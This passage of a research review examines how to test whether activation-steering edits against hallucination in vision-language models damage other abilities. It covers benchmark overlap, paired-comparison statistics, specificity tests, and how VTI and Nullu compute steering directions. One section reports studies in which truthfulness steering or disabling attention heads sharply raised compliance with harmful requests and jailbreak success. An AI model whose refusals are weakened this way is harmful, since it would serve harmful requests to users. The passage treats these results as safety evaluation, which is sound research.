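Researchers often leave out the text-only tests in the last row. *Staying VIGILant* (2026), whose method retrains the model, includes both MMLU and GSM8K, but the studies of inference-time edits compared further down use only tests with images. Leaving out text-only tests matters most for methods that add a fixed direction to every token, because these act whether or not there is an image. The head edit that made the text-only LLaMA-7B more truthful also made it worse at predicting web text.

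Other methods are inactive when there is no image. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* proposes BRACS, which shifts the residual stream only when the model's attention to the image tokens drops below a threshold. Without image tokens, there is no such attention to measure, so BRACS does nothing and an ordinary text-only test would show no loss. A better test would be to ask a text question in a conversation that already contains an image.

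A method's acknowledged limits are a good guide to what to test. BRACS raises the model's attention to the image as a whole but does not control which parts receive that attention. Its designers therefore expect that correcting errors in spatial relations, counting and text reading may require a different design. MME has subtasks for all three, but they report only the MME total, which could hide a loss on any one of them.

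The unmodified model must also score clearly above chance on a test for the test to reveal a loss of ability. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on three models with 7 billion parameters each. MMStar's questions have four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. Unmodified LLaVA-NeXT scored 25.2 percent on mathematics and 17.6 percent on science and technology. An edit could erase the model's scientific knowledge without lowering its science and technology score. A score that far below chance also suggests a problem other than ignorance, such as a preference for one option letter or replies that never name an option.

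### Keep tests of the target apart

A test overlaps with the target if a fall in hallucination would by itself improve the score. POPE, CHAIR and AMBER plainly overlap, as do MME's existence, count, position and colour subtasks. A model that stops confirming absent objects will score higher on existence, and for half the questions in the other three, it must reject a false statement about the image. A gain on these four subtasks shows that the intervention reduced hallucination, but not that the model kept its other abilities.

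Papers do not always make clear whether an MME score covers these four subtasks or the whole benchmark. The MME "total" of about 700 in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) looks like the sum of the four subtask scores, which has a maximum of 800. *CAI* (2025), which edits attention, reports the two separately. On the four subtasks, it gained 76.2 points with LLaVA-1.5, 50.0 with Qwen-VL-Chat and 66.6 with LLaVA-NeXT.

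Gains of that size can outweigh losses on the other subtasks in the full total. If the four subtasks rise by 76 points and the total rises by only 50, the other ten have lost 26 points. Anyone using MME as a capability test should therefore report the combined score for those ten, which has a maximum of 2,000.

Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SteerVLM*, claim that their steering module preserves performance on off-target tasks. The module is mainly meant to make a model write from a chosen point of view, and the off-target task is POPE, a hallucination benchmark. For that test, however, they steered the model with prompts against hallucination, such as "describes only visible elements", which made POPE the target task. The rise in accuracy from 84.5 to 86.4 percent therefore does not show whether steering preserves reading, counting or reasoning.

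A hallucination test can still reveal severe damage to a model. In the same comparison, an older method called CAA, which adds the average difference between two sets of activations, cut LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 84.5 to 56.2 percent, with an F1 of 69.5. If half the questions concerned objects in the image, these scores imply that the model could barely distinguish present objects from absent ones, since it said yes to nearly all of the former and about 87 percent of the latter.

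Overlap can also come from the data used to build or tune a method. AFTER, one of the methods that Fazli and colleagues tested, edits the outputs of 64 attention heads. Both the choice of heads and a small auxiliary network come from AMBER data, so AFTER's AMBER score is not an independent result. Similarly, BRACS's strength, threshold and layers were chosen on POPE's adversarial questions, and its reported POPE scores use those settings. A researcher who uses a capability test to choose a strength likewise needs other questions for the final comparison.

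### How large a change must be to count

The two versions of the model answer the same n questions, so the comparison should be made question by question. In Huang's notation, n₁₀ is the number of questions that only the unmodified model gets right and n₀₁ the number that only the edited model gets right. The change in accuracy is:

Δ = (n₀₁ − n₁₀) / n

Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing. To find the standard error, give each question a value of +1 if the edit repaired the answer, −1 if it broke the answer and 0 otherwise. The mean of these values is Δ. The mean of their squares is f, the share of questions whose correctness changed, because both +1 and −1 have a square of 1. The variance is therefore f − Δ², and:

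SE = √((f − Δ²) / n) ≈ √(f / n)

The approximation works because Δ² is usually tiny. For example, Δ² is 0.0002 for a fall of 1.5 points. The table gives the standard error in percentage points.

| Share of answers changed | n = 250 | n = 400 | n = 1,500 | n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

By the usual convention, a change of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance. If 5 percent of answers changed, a fall of 0.3 points on 5,000 questions is about one standard error, so it falls within that range. A fall of 1.5 points on the same questions is nearly five standard errors and is unlikely to be chance. On 400 questions, a 1.5-point fall would be only 1.3 standard errors.

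Treating the two scores as if they came from different questions makes the estimate of their difference much less precise. For a model with 70 percent accuracy on 5,000 questions, it raises the standard error of the difference from 0.3 to 0.9 points.

The counts also show how much the edit disturbed the model. Suppose the unmodified model gets 3,500 of 5,000 questions right, and the edit breaks 163 of those answers and repairs 87 of the wrong ones. Accuracy falls by 1.5 points. Huang's harm rate, the share of right answers that turned wrong, is 163 / 3,500, or 4.7 percent. The repair rate is 87 / 1,500, or 5.8 percent. An edit that broke 76 answers and repaired none would lower accuracy by the same amount but disturb the model far less.

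A model may have lost ability even when the change in its score is within the noise. If the score falls by 0.3 points with 5 percent of answers changed, an interval of two standard errors either side runs from −0.9 to +0.3 on 5,000 questions, which rules out a loss of a full point. On 400 questions, it runs from −2.5 to +1.9, so the model could have lost two points. Showing that ability was preserved requires setting a tolerable loss in advance and finding an interval that excludes a larger one.

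The formula assumes that the questions are independent and that only the edit changes the answers. A model tends to get questions about the same image right or wrong together, so the true error is larger than the formula's estimate. Random sampling of tokens also changes some answers without any edit. Greedy decoding avoids this, and if sampling is used, a second run of the unmodified model will show how many answers change.

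### What recent studies found

Several studies from 2026 report broad benchmark scores before and after an intervention. Fazli and colleagues tested AFTER and CEI, which adds a summary of the input at layer 10. The figures for BRACS and SPIN come from the BRACS paper. *REVIS* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares VTI with its own method, which adds a direction at one deep layer. It also includes scores on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. Scores are percentages, except on MME, which has a maximum of 2,800, and LLaVA-Bench, which uses a language model's ratings.

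| Model | Method | Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | CEI | MMStar | 32.0 | 28.3 | −3.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CEI | MMStar | 32.8 | 31.4 | −1.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | CEI | MMStar | 33.6 | 33.7 | +0.1 |
| InstructBLIP | AFTER | MMStar | 32.0 | 33.1 | +1.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AFTER | MMStar | 32.8 | 32.4 | −0.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | AFTER | MMStar | 33.6 | 33.1 | −0.5 |
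| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VTI | MME | 2,327.5 | 2,083.8 | −243.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | REVIS | MME | 2,327.5 | 2,345.3 | +17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | REVIS | MMMU-Pro | 34.8 | 35.7 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | REVIS | MMMU-Pro | 42.2 | 43.5 | +1.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | BRACS | MMBench | 72.72 | 72.83 | +0.11 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | BRACS | LLaVA-Bench | 58.2 | 54.8 | −3.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | SPIN | MMBench | 75.26 | 74.22 | −1.04 |
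| Qwen-VL-Chat | SPIN | LLaVA-Bench | 65.5 | 50.5 | −15.0 |

None of these papers gives the share of answers that changed, so we can only guess the standard errors. On the pessimistic assumption that the original and altered models made unrelated errors, about 42 percent of answers would change, and the standard error on MMStar's 1,500 questions would be 1.7 points. CEI's fall of 3.7 points on InstructBLIP is more than twice that, so it is unlikely to be noise alone. But it is the largest of six MMStar changes, and the largest of several measured changes tends to overstate the true change. The other five are between 0.1 and 1.4 points and could all be noise.

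The InstructBLIP results also suggest that how much ability a model loses does not depend only on how much its hallucination falls. CEI lowered CHAIR_S from 50.8 to 30.4 percent and AFTER lowered it to 30.6, with recall at 69.2 and 69.4 respectively. The two methods are practically equal on captions, but their MMStar scores differ by 4.8 points.

VTI's loss of 244 points on MME is far too large to be due to chance, and 223 of those points come from the perception subtasks. The MM-Vet scores that Wu and colleagues report also suggest a loss. It is less clear how far these results apply to VTI in general, because they come from a competitor's run, which is weaker evidence than a run at a strength chosen for that model. In the same experiments, with captions of up to 512 tokens, VTI raised CHAIR_S from 31 to 35 percent, so the configuration they ran also failed to reduce hallucination.

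The widest gap in the table is between multiple-choice and open-ended tests. SPIN lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's MMBench score by one point, left MMMU unchanged and raised MME by 16 points, but it lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 15 points. A researcher who ran only the first three tests would probably have concluded that ability was preserved. SPIN also reduced hallucination the most on this model under greedy decoding, lowering CHAIR_S from 46.6 to 31.0 percent.

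All five methods in the BRACS paper lowered LLaVA-Bench scores on both models, by 0.4 to 15.0 points. BRACS lowered them by 3.4 and 2.7 points, which does not fit the paper's statement that it matches or improves scores on four general benchmarks. Those two losses may be noise, since the original LLaVA's scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points between runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 for the difference between two runs. Three other methods lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's score by 9 to 15 points, well beyond that variation.

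Answer length probably explains why open-ended tests can show losses that multiple-choice tests miss. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, and a small shift in the scores rarely changes which letter ranks first. In an open-ended answer, the edit acts on every token, and each altered word becomes part of the input for the next. LLaVA-Bench also rewards detail, so shorter answers tend to score lower. Every capability suite should therefore include at least one open-ended test, with the average answer length reported beside the score.

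### Opposite changes inside an average

CEI changed LLaVA-NeXT's average score by only +0.1, but science and technology rose by 5.6 points and mathematics fell by 5.6. Each category has 250 questions, so each change is a net 14 answers. If 20 percent of answers changed, 5.6 points would be two standard errors, which is borderline. Scores in both categories are near or below chance, so the swings may be little more than different guesses, but the average would also have hidden a real loss of mathematical ability. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation*, Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026) claim to keep 97.4 percent of general capability, and a single figure like this could hide a loss in the same way.

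A large change in a subtask score may reflect only a handful of questions. *ONLY* (2025) reports MM-Vet scores by skill. With VCD, a contrastive decoding method, the total rose from 26.1 to 30.9, while mathematics fell from 11.5 to 3.8. The published mathematics scores are all multiples of 1/26, so this two-thirds drop probably amounts to two questions out of 26.

*HALMES* (2026), which applies contrastive decoding selectively rather than throughout an answer, is a similar case. With VCD on Qwen3-VL-8B, its total MME score rose by 1.67 percent and its position score by 6.74 percent, but its colour score fell by 5.00 percent. Two wrong answers on different images would be enough to lower a perfect colour score from 200 to 190, a drop of exactly 5.00 percent.

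A pattern across many comparisons is stronger evidence than a change in any single subtask. Fazli and colleagues found that MMStar's fine-grained perception score fell in 14 of 18 combinations of model and method, and they conclude that the interventions systematically damage this ability. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the six methods on each model are compared with the same unmodified run. If that run scored high by luck, all six methods will appear to have lowered the score. Testing the suspected ability with more questions would settle whether the loss is real. Researchers should name the abilities they suspect beforehand, because among 20 subtasks that did not really change, about one will pass the two-standard-error mark by chance.

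### Why a score can rise

A higher capability score after an edit doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses the image better, though authors tend to read it that way. In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned attention scores in selected layers of four models with random noise and ran seven benchmarks, including POPE, MMMU and MathVista. Of the 28 scores, 24 rose. LLaVA-OneVision's score on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, rose from 56.7 to 59.1 percent. POPE scores rose for all four models, by 0.6 to 1.3 points.

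Noise contains no information about the image, so the models cannot have learned anything new from it. Xi and colleagues conclude that much of the attention to image tokens is redundant or goes to the wrong places. If so, disturbing that attention does little harm and may remove a distraction. Part of the rise may also come from the choice of layers, which differed between models (18 to 23 in LLaVA-1.5, for example, but 1 to 27 in Qwen2.5-VL). If the layers were chosen using the benchmark scores, those scores will overstate how much the noise helps.

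Luck in the unmodified run can produce apparent gains as well as losses. In the BRACS paper, all five methods raised LLaVA-1.5's MMMU score by 0.6 to 1.1 points, although they work in quite different ways. The paper describes MMMU as having 11,500 questions, but 11 of its 12 MMMU scores are multiples of 1/900, which fits the benchmark's 900-question validation set. BRACS's gain of 1.12 points would then be ten questions. If 5 percent of answers changed, the standard error would be 0.75 points and the gain about 1.5 standard errors. With 11,500 questions, the same gain would be more than five standard errors.

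A rise in score may also depend on the baseline. The gains in *HALMES* are relative to the same contrastive decoding methods applied throughout the answer, not to the unmodified model. If full contrastive decoding had lowered the model's MME score by 5 percent, a gain of 1.67 percent would recover only about a third of the loss. On yes/no tests such as MME, a shift in the threshold for "yes" or an edit that makes the model follow the answer format more reliably can also raise the score.

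Comparing the intervention with a random edit of the same size, in the same layers and on the same questions, separates most of these causes from a real improvement. If the random edit raises the score as much, the intervention's direction contributed nothing to the gain.

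## Test related behaviours and unfamiliar inputs

An edit can damage a behaviour close to its target, such as confirming objects that are present, without affecting reading or arithmetic. The damage may also appear only on inputs unlike those researchers used to build the edit.

### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity, the degree to which an intervention changes only its target, into three kinds:

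- General specificity: the model stays fluent and keeps its performance on unrelated tasks.
- Control specificity: the model keeps behaviours closely related to the target.
- Robust specificity: the model keeps those related behaviours when the inputs change, for example when a prompt contains misleading text.

They measure each kind by the change in a score after steering.

Robust specificity is tested less often than whether the intended improvement carries over to new inputs. For example, *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that steering lowered AMBER's CHAIR, which measures the hallucination that steering is meant to reduce, in all 30 combinations of model and language. Robust specificity would require the steered models to mention as many real objects as before in each language, or to confirm as many true statements.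 The paper has partial evidence on object coverage, because most combinations of language and metric improved on benchmarks that measure it.

### An experiment with irrelevant passages

Goyal and Daumé tested instruction-tuned versions of four text-only models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. One experiment concerned faithfulness hallucination, in which a model ignores a passage in its prompt and answers from memory. Its questions came from NQSwap, which pairs each question with its original passage and an altered one. Goyal and Daumé wrote a third, irrelevant passage themselves. One of their examples asks who won the NCAA basketball championship in 1994, and the true answer is Arkansas.

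| Passage before the question | Answer that counts as right | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Duke won in 1994 (altered) | Duke | The target: following the passage |
| None | Arkansas | Control specificity |
| Kentucky won in 1996 (irrelevant) | Arkansas | Robust specificity |

They compared five steering methods. DiffMean adds the difference between the average activations on desired and undesired answers. LinearProbe uses the weights of a classifier that separates the two groups. SSV trains a vector directly to make the desired answers more likely, and ReFT-r1 combines that objective with a classifier. PartialOR computes one direction for the target and another for the related behaviour, reduces the overlap between them, and removes the resulting direction from the activations.

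Goyal and Daumé gave each method 256 training examples and 100 validation examples. The desired examples paired an altered passage with the answer it supported, and the undesired ones paired the same passage with the answer from the model's memory. To protect the related behaviour, they added questions without a passage, paired with the original answer. They chose the strength and position of each edit to balance the target behaviour against the related one, then tested on 500 questions per condition and averaged three runs.

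The next table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct answer before steering, and the range across the five methods after steering.

| Model | Altered passage | No passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 → 52–57 | 49 → 43–52 | 46 → 21–25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55 → 76–82 | 42 → 39–47 | 25 → 1–8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 → 60–67 | 32 → 25–32 | 22 → 4–8 |
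| Gemma-2-2B | 55 → 63–69 | 18 → 14–20 | 14 → 1–4 |

All 20 combinations of model and method followed altered passages better but did much worse with an irrelevant one. Accuracy without a passage changed by at most 7 points. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K also stayed mostly stable, but SSV lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 27 and 17 points respectively. ReFT-r1 barely changed Qwen's benchmark scores but raised its perplexity from 3.8 to about 14.8 (lower perplexity means more fluent text).

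A drop in percentage points can understate the loss for a model that started with low accuracy. With irrelevant passages, Gemma's accuracy fell by 10 to 13 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 21 to 25. But Gemma started at 14 percent, so it lost at least 71 percent of its right answers, while Llama-3.1-8B lost about half.

Irrelevant passages also hurt the unmodified models, so the fairest measure of the damage is how much steering adds to that effect:

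D = (S_irrelevant − S_none) − (U_irrelevant − U_none)

Here S is the steered model's accuracy and U is the unmodified model's. For Qwen with DiffMean, D = (4 − 40) − (25 − 42) = −19 points. An irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 17 points in the unmodified model and by 36 points in the steered model.

The training examples may explain this. They include passages that the model should follow and questions with no passage, but no passages that it should ignore. A direction that encodes "answer from the passage" therefore fits them as well as one that encodes "answer from the passage if it settles the question". The validation examples covered only the same two conditions, so they could not reveal the difference either.

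It is less certain how often the steered models were misled. Exact matching counts a misled answer such as "Kentucky" as wrong, but it also counts a cautious answer such as "the passage does not give the 1994 winner" as wrong. Goyal and Daumé attribute the whole loss to distraction. Counting the answers that name the wrong team would show how much of the loss distraction explains. Huang similarly recommends testing methods that edit token scores separately on correct passages, misleading passages and passages that omit the answer.

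Goyal and Daumé found a similar result when they steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models still refused most plainly harmful requests but became more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

All of this evidence comes from text-only models. Steering a VLM against hallucination usually aims to make it rely more on the image, so misleading text in the prompt might affect it less after steering, not more. The framework carries over to VLMs, but the size and even the direction of the side effect need to be tested separately.

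### Truthfulness and refusal

Interventions that make language models more truthful can also make them less likely to refuse harmful requests. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another text-only model. They trained a small add-on to give wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and extracted from it a single direction towards false answers. A negative α therefore steers the model away from false answers.

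They measured accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions. They also measured the share of harmful requests from AdvBench and StrongReject that got an unsafe reply (the attack success rate). All figures are percentages.

| α | TruthfulQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| −2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
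| −3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| −4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| −5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

Up to α = −2 the model stayed fairly safe but was hardly more truthful. At α = −3 it made its first substantial gain in truthfulness, 5.8 points, but unsafe replies also rose sharply. Two existing methods for improving truthfulness, ITI and TruthX, also raised the attack success rate.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to attention heads that serve both functions. They disabled heads one at a time and recorded which ones made wrong answers more likely and which made refusals more likely. The two groups overlapped, and disabling 20 of the shared heads made the model comply with many more harmful requests. That last result is weaker support than it seems, because they chose those heads partly for their role in refusal, so disabling them should weaken refusal whether or not they also affect truthfulness.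 The table also includes no random direction for comparison, so a push of that size might weaken refusal whichever way it points.

The proposed remedy protects refusal during fine-tuning by removing the part of each weight update that would alter features linked to refusal. The resulting model had an attack success rate of 0.6 percent on AdvBench, compared with 2.9 percent after ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA (which trains small added matrices). Its average accuracy on other tasks was about a point lower. Because the method changes how a model learns, the result does not show that editing the activations of a finished model can avoid the trade-off.

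*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) found milder effects in a broader study of three text-only models. It tested five methods of steering against hallucination and measured changes in refusal, bias, moral judgement, political views and social behaviour. Successful reductions in hallucination generally had few side effects, and average changes in reasoning stayed below 2 percent. But there were serious exceptions. Steering Llama-3.1-8B against answers that contradict the prompt, using a version that acts only on selected prompts, made the model comply with more harmful requests, agree more often with toxic statements and do worse on moral questions. Steering also moved Gemma-2-2B's political views to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right.

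The strength of the edits may explain much of the difference between the two studies. In their standard setting, Siu and colleagues discarded any edit that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. When they dropped this filter, side effects often more than doubled. The worst losses in Mahmoud and colleagues' table likewise appear only at strengths of −3 and beyond.

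Images also affect how often a VLM refuses harmful requests. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) compares the refusal rates of ten unedited models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7 percent of directly harmful requests without an image, but 76.9 percent when a harmful image came with them. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6 percent without an image and between 88 and 99 percent with one, even when the image was blank. An edit that changes how much weight a model gives the image could therefore raise or lower its refusal rate.

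### What VLM studies have tested

VLM studies have covered parts of the framework, but none of those below measured refusal of harmful requests after an edit against hallucination.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) did the most careful work on related behaviour in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*. They steered three VLMs to decline questions that the image cannot answer, such as questions with a false premise. The steering direction is the model's average activation on questions it had declined, minus its average on questions it had answered. Steering could make a model decline everything, so they also made four simple requests, such as "List the main objects visible in the image", about each of 176 images. No model refused any of the 704 requests, before or after steering. Accuracy on 650 MMMU questions changed by less than half a point.

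They also tested seven versions of the prompt, which gave different instructions about refusing or no such instructions. In all 21 combinations of model and prompt, the models declined a larger share of unanswerable questions when steered, with increases of 1.1 to 15.1 points. For two of the prompts, they also tried steering with a random direction and with one computed from shuffled labels. Neither produced a clear increase, so the effect of the original steering was not just the result of disturbing the models.

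The 704 requests reuse the same 176 images, so zero refusals is weaker evidence than it looks. With no refusals on 176 independent images, the true rate could be as high as 1.7 percent (3/176, at 95 percent confidence). A request for a general description is also very different from an unanswerable question. A harder test would ask something specific that the image does answer, such as the colour of a visible car. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not cover answerable questions in general. The reasons for the new refusals were also mixed, with between 43 and 82 percent citing missing visual evidence, depending on the model and prompt.

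Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, steered models to answer from the image when it conflicts with what they have learned, as with a picture of a blue banana. They tested 293 images with altered colours and counted the wrong answers that steering corrected and the correct answers it made wrong. In InternVL2, adding a direction corrected 16 answers and made 6 wrong, a net gain of 3.4 points. In Qwen2-VL, it corrected 11 and made 1 wrong.

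All of the test images showed objects in unusual colours. The direction was the average activation on altered images minus the average on normal ones, so it may partly encode that an object has an unusual colour. An edit using such a direction would score well on images of blue bananas but might make the model call a yellow banana blue. Asking the same questions about the unaltered images would test for this.

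The closest VLM evidence on misleading text in the prompt comes from medicine. In *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026) showed four VLMs chest X-rays with the wrong written report and asked whether the image supported or contradicted it. None of the models answered "contradicts". They then added a direction computed from mismatched and matched pairs to InternVL2-8B's internal representations, at strengths up to 20. The model still never answered "contradicts", but "supports" fell from 89.8 to 83.1 percent and "inconclusive" rose from 8.5 to 16.9 percent. These percentages fit a sample of 59 pairs, in which case "inconclusive" would have risen from 5 answers to 10.

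Eldagla and colleagues checked for false alarms by applying the same steering to correctly matched pairs, and again got no "contradicts" verdicts. This control is not very informative, because the steering did not produce that verdict on any pair. The share of correct reports that the model newly called "inconclusive" would be more informative. The experiment also could not have shown a loss of robustness, because the unmodified model never contradicted a wrong report either.

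Tests on damaged images are rare. *ClipTTT* (2026) notes that earlier methods applied at test time reduce hallucination on clean images but do not explicitly address corrupted ones. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026) does test damaged images, using a version of LLaVA-1.5 retrained with its method. Rotation and cropping did little harm, while random noise and masking 30 or 60 percent of the image increased hallucination on AMBER. But the comparison leaves out the original LLaVA-1.5, so it cannot show whether the method made the model more or less fragile.

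### A checklist for VLMs

The three levels translate into tests that a researcher can run on any edited VLM:

| Level | Example test | Sign of damage |
|---|---|---|
| General | An arithmetic problem in text, asked in a conversation that already contains a photo | Right answers turn wrong |
| Control | "There is a dog in the image", for a photo with a dog | The model rejects more true statements |
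| Robust | The same statement and photo, after a caption that mentions only a cat | The caption changes more answers than it did before the edit |

The general row supplements the standard capability benchmarks. The control row should pair each true statement with a false one about the same image, as MME does. Pang and colleagues report a check of this kind, in which hallucinations fell and correct judgements rose at the strengths they selected. A second control test should use specific questions that the image answers and count those that the original model answered but the altered model declines.

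The robust row works best with three captions for each photo: one correct, one false and one true but irrelevant. To produce the irrelevant caption, *When Helpful Text Hurts* (2026) gives a language model the image, the question and the answer options, and has it write one accurate sentence about something else, such as the background or the style of the picture. The sentence must not help answer the question or mention any option. Noise, masking and unfamiliar prompt wording can replace the captions in the same design.

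Each robust test needs four scores, one for each model (edited and unmodified) on each type of input (normal and changed). D separates the harm added by the edit from the harm the caption or noise causes without it. D is less precise than a single change in score. If each of the two changes has a standard error of 1.2 points and their errors are independent, D has a standard error of about 1.7, so a robust test needs roughly twice as many questions for the same precision.

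Safety should have its own control test, in which both models receive the same harmful requests with no image, a blank image, an ordinary photo and a harmful image. These conditions are needed because the image alone can change the refusal rate by more than ten points. Adding a jailbreak prompt to each request makes this a robust test.

Researchers should leave at least one kind of changed input out of building and tuning the edit. Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning on known jailbreaks may not protect a model against new ones, and the same could be true of captions. A researcher who adds false captions to the training examples could keep irrelevant captions and noisy images for the final test.

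## Compute a direction that leaves ordinary ability intact

Some of the damage these tests detect begins when researchers compute a direction that also contains features necessary for ordinary descriptions.

### The standard construction

Most methods follow the same four steps:

1. Collect pairs of inputs that differ in the unwanted behaviour. A pair can be one image with a faithful and a hallucinated caption, or an intact image and a damaged copy.
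2. Run the model on both inputs and record the activations at each layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens.
3. Subtract one activation from the other within each pair.
4. Combine the differences into one direction, or into a few.

The simplest way to combine the N differences is to take their mean. The alternative is to stack them as the rows of a matrix E and compute its singular value decomposition, E = UΣVᵀ. The first column of V is the main component, the direction along which the differences have the largest total squared length. The first k columns span a subspace.

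The mean and the main component can point in different directions. The differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) have the mean (3, 0), and their main component also lies along the first axis if the mean is not subtracted. But principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first, which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their main component lies along the second axis, where the two original differences have opposite signs. The sign of a component is also arbitrary. This doesn't affect removing the component, but adding it requires checking which way it points.

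With caption pairs, the model usually reads text it did not generate, so the activations show how it represents a false caption it is given. This may differ from its internal state when it hallucinates an object.

### VTI adds a vector

Liu and colleagues designed VTI after measuring how much image features change under mild noise. Most features were stable, but about 15 percent varied considerably. Averaging the features over several noisy copies of an image reduced hallucination, although noise alone increased it. Averaging for every new image would be slow, so VTI estimates its effect once and then adds that estimate as a fixed vector.

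For each example image v, they apply m random masks C₁ to Cₘ and record the image encoder's activations. The shift is the average over the masked copies minus the activation for the intact image:

Δ = (1/m) Σᵢ h(Cᵢ(v)) − h(v)

They repeat this for a few dozen images and take the main component of the shifts, separately for each encoder layer and token position. This step should discard whatever is specific to one image.

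The text direction comes from accurate captions, each paired with a version that a GPT model rewrote to include hallucinations. For each pair, Liu and colleagues subtract the hallucinated caption's last-token activation from the accurate caption's, and again take the main component of these differences at each layer. At run time, they add α times the visual direction throughout the image encoder and β times the text direction throughout the language model.

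Each direction reduces hallucination on its own. On LLaVA-1.5, the visual direction alone lowered CHAIR_S from 51.0 to 43.2 percent and the text direction alone lowered it to 41.0, compared with 35.8 for the full method. To check for lost information, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the image features. Its accuracy was only about 62 percent after plain averaging, while the fixed visual vector reduced it only slightly.

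That check doesn't cover the text direction, and the method for computing that direction doesn't separate hallucination from other differences between the captions. When Wu and colleagues ran VTI on Qwen2.5-VL with captions of up to 64 tokens, CHAIR_S fell from 14 to 9 percent, but the MM-Vet score also fell, from 70.18 to 56.38.

### Nullu projects a subspace out of the weights

*Nullu* also starts with true captions and versions that GPT-3.5 altered, in this case by inserting objects that a model would be likely to imagine. It averages the activations over all tokens of each caption, stacks the differences in E, and keeps the first k columns of V as a matrix V_k. It then edits the MLP weights W in the second half of the language model:

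W′ = (I − V_k V_kᵀ) W

In the paper's notation, an activation is a row vector x and the layer computes xW. The edited layer computes x(I − V_k V_kᵀ)W, which is the same as removing the subspace from the activation just before it enters the MLP. The residual stream still carries the removed part, and the attention heads can still use it. The edit adds no computation at run time because the new weights replace the old ones.

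Removing more components did not steadily reduce hallucination. LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIR_S of 20.4 percent unmodified, 20.2 at k = 2, 15.2 at k = 4, 17.8 at k = 8 and 17.2 at k = 16. BLEU, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches human reference captions, was highest at k = 4 and lowest at k = 16. The extra components may therefore contain mostly ordinary language features.

*Nullu* also supports its claim that the subspace represents hallucination by subtracting the edited model's activations from the original model's. The part of this difference inside the subspace is about ten times as long as it is for random vectors. This is weak evidence, because the edit removes exactly that subspace from the MLPs' inputs, so the difference would tend to lie there whatever the subspace represented.

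As evidence on general capability, the paper reports that LLaVA-1.5's MME perception score rose from 1,246 to 1,331 and its score on the text-reading subtask rose from 76 to 122. But Wu and colleagues measured a perception score of 1,455 for the unmodified model, so the gain may partly make up for an evaluation set-up in which the original model did badly.

### How a difference picks up shared features

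Suppose activations have two coordinates, one measuring how much spatial detail a caption contains and the other how much invented content. Two faithful captions have activations (2, 0) and (4, 0), and two hallucinated ones have (5, 3) and (7, 3). The hallucinated captions also happen to contain more spatial detail.

The means are (3, 0) and (6, 3), so the difference is d = (3, 3). Half of its squared length comes from detail, which is not an error. The faithful activations all lie along the first axis, so orthogonal projection subtracts the part of d along that axis:

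(3, 3) − (3, 0) = (0, 3)

The table shows what happens when each direction is fully removed from two of the activations.

| Activation | After removing (3, 3) | After removing (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, (4, 0) | (2, −2) | (4, 0) |
| Hallucinated, (5, 3) | (1, −1) | (5, 0) |

The raw difference removes half of the faithful caption's detail and moves its invention coordinate to a value that neither group had before. The projected direction leaves the faithful caption unchanged and removes only the invention from the other caption.

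Nullu's subspace may contain shared features of this kind. The vocabulary words that best match its directions include "left", "nearby", "background" and "position", all of which are useful in accurate descriptions. *Nullu* interprets them as habits of the language model, since such words are also common when the model describes distorted images. Both interpretations could be right. The position score on MME did not fall after the edit (104.4 before, 105.6 after), but that subtask has only 60 questions.

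MESA addresses the problem before computing the direction, by training the image damage to leave most other predictions unchanged. The next two methods still use simple pairs and clean the direction after computing it.

### MPD removes the faithful subspace first

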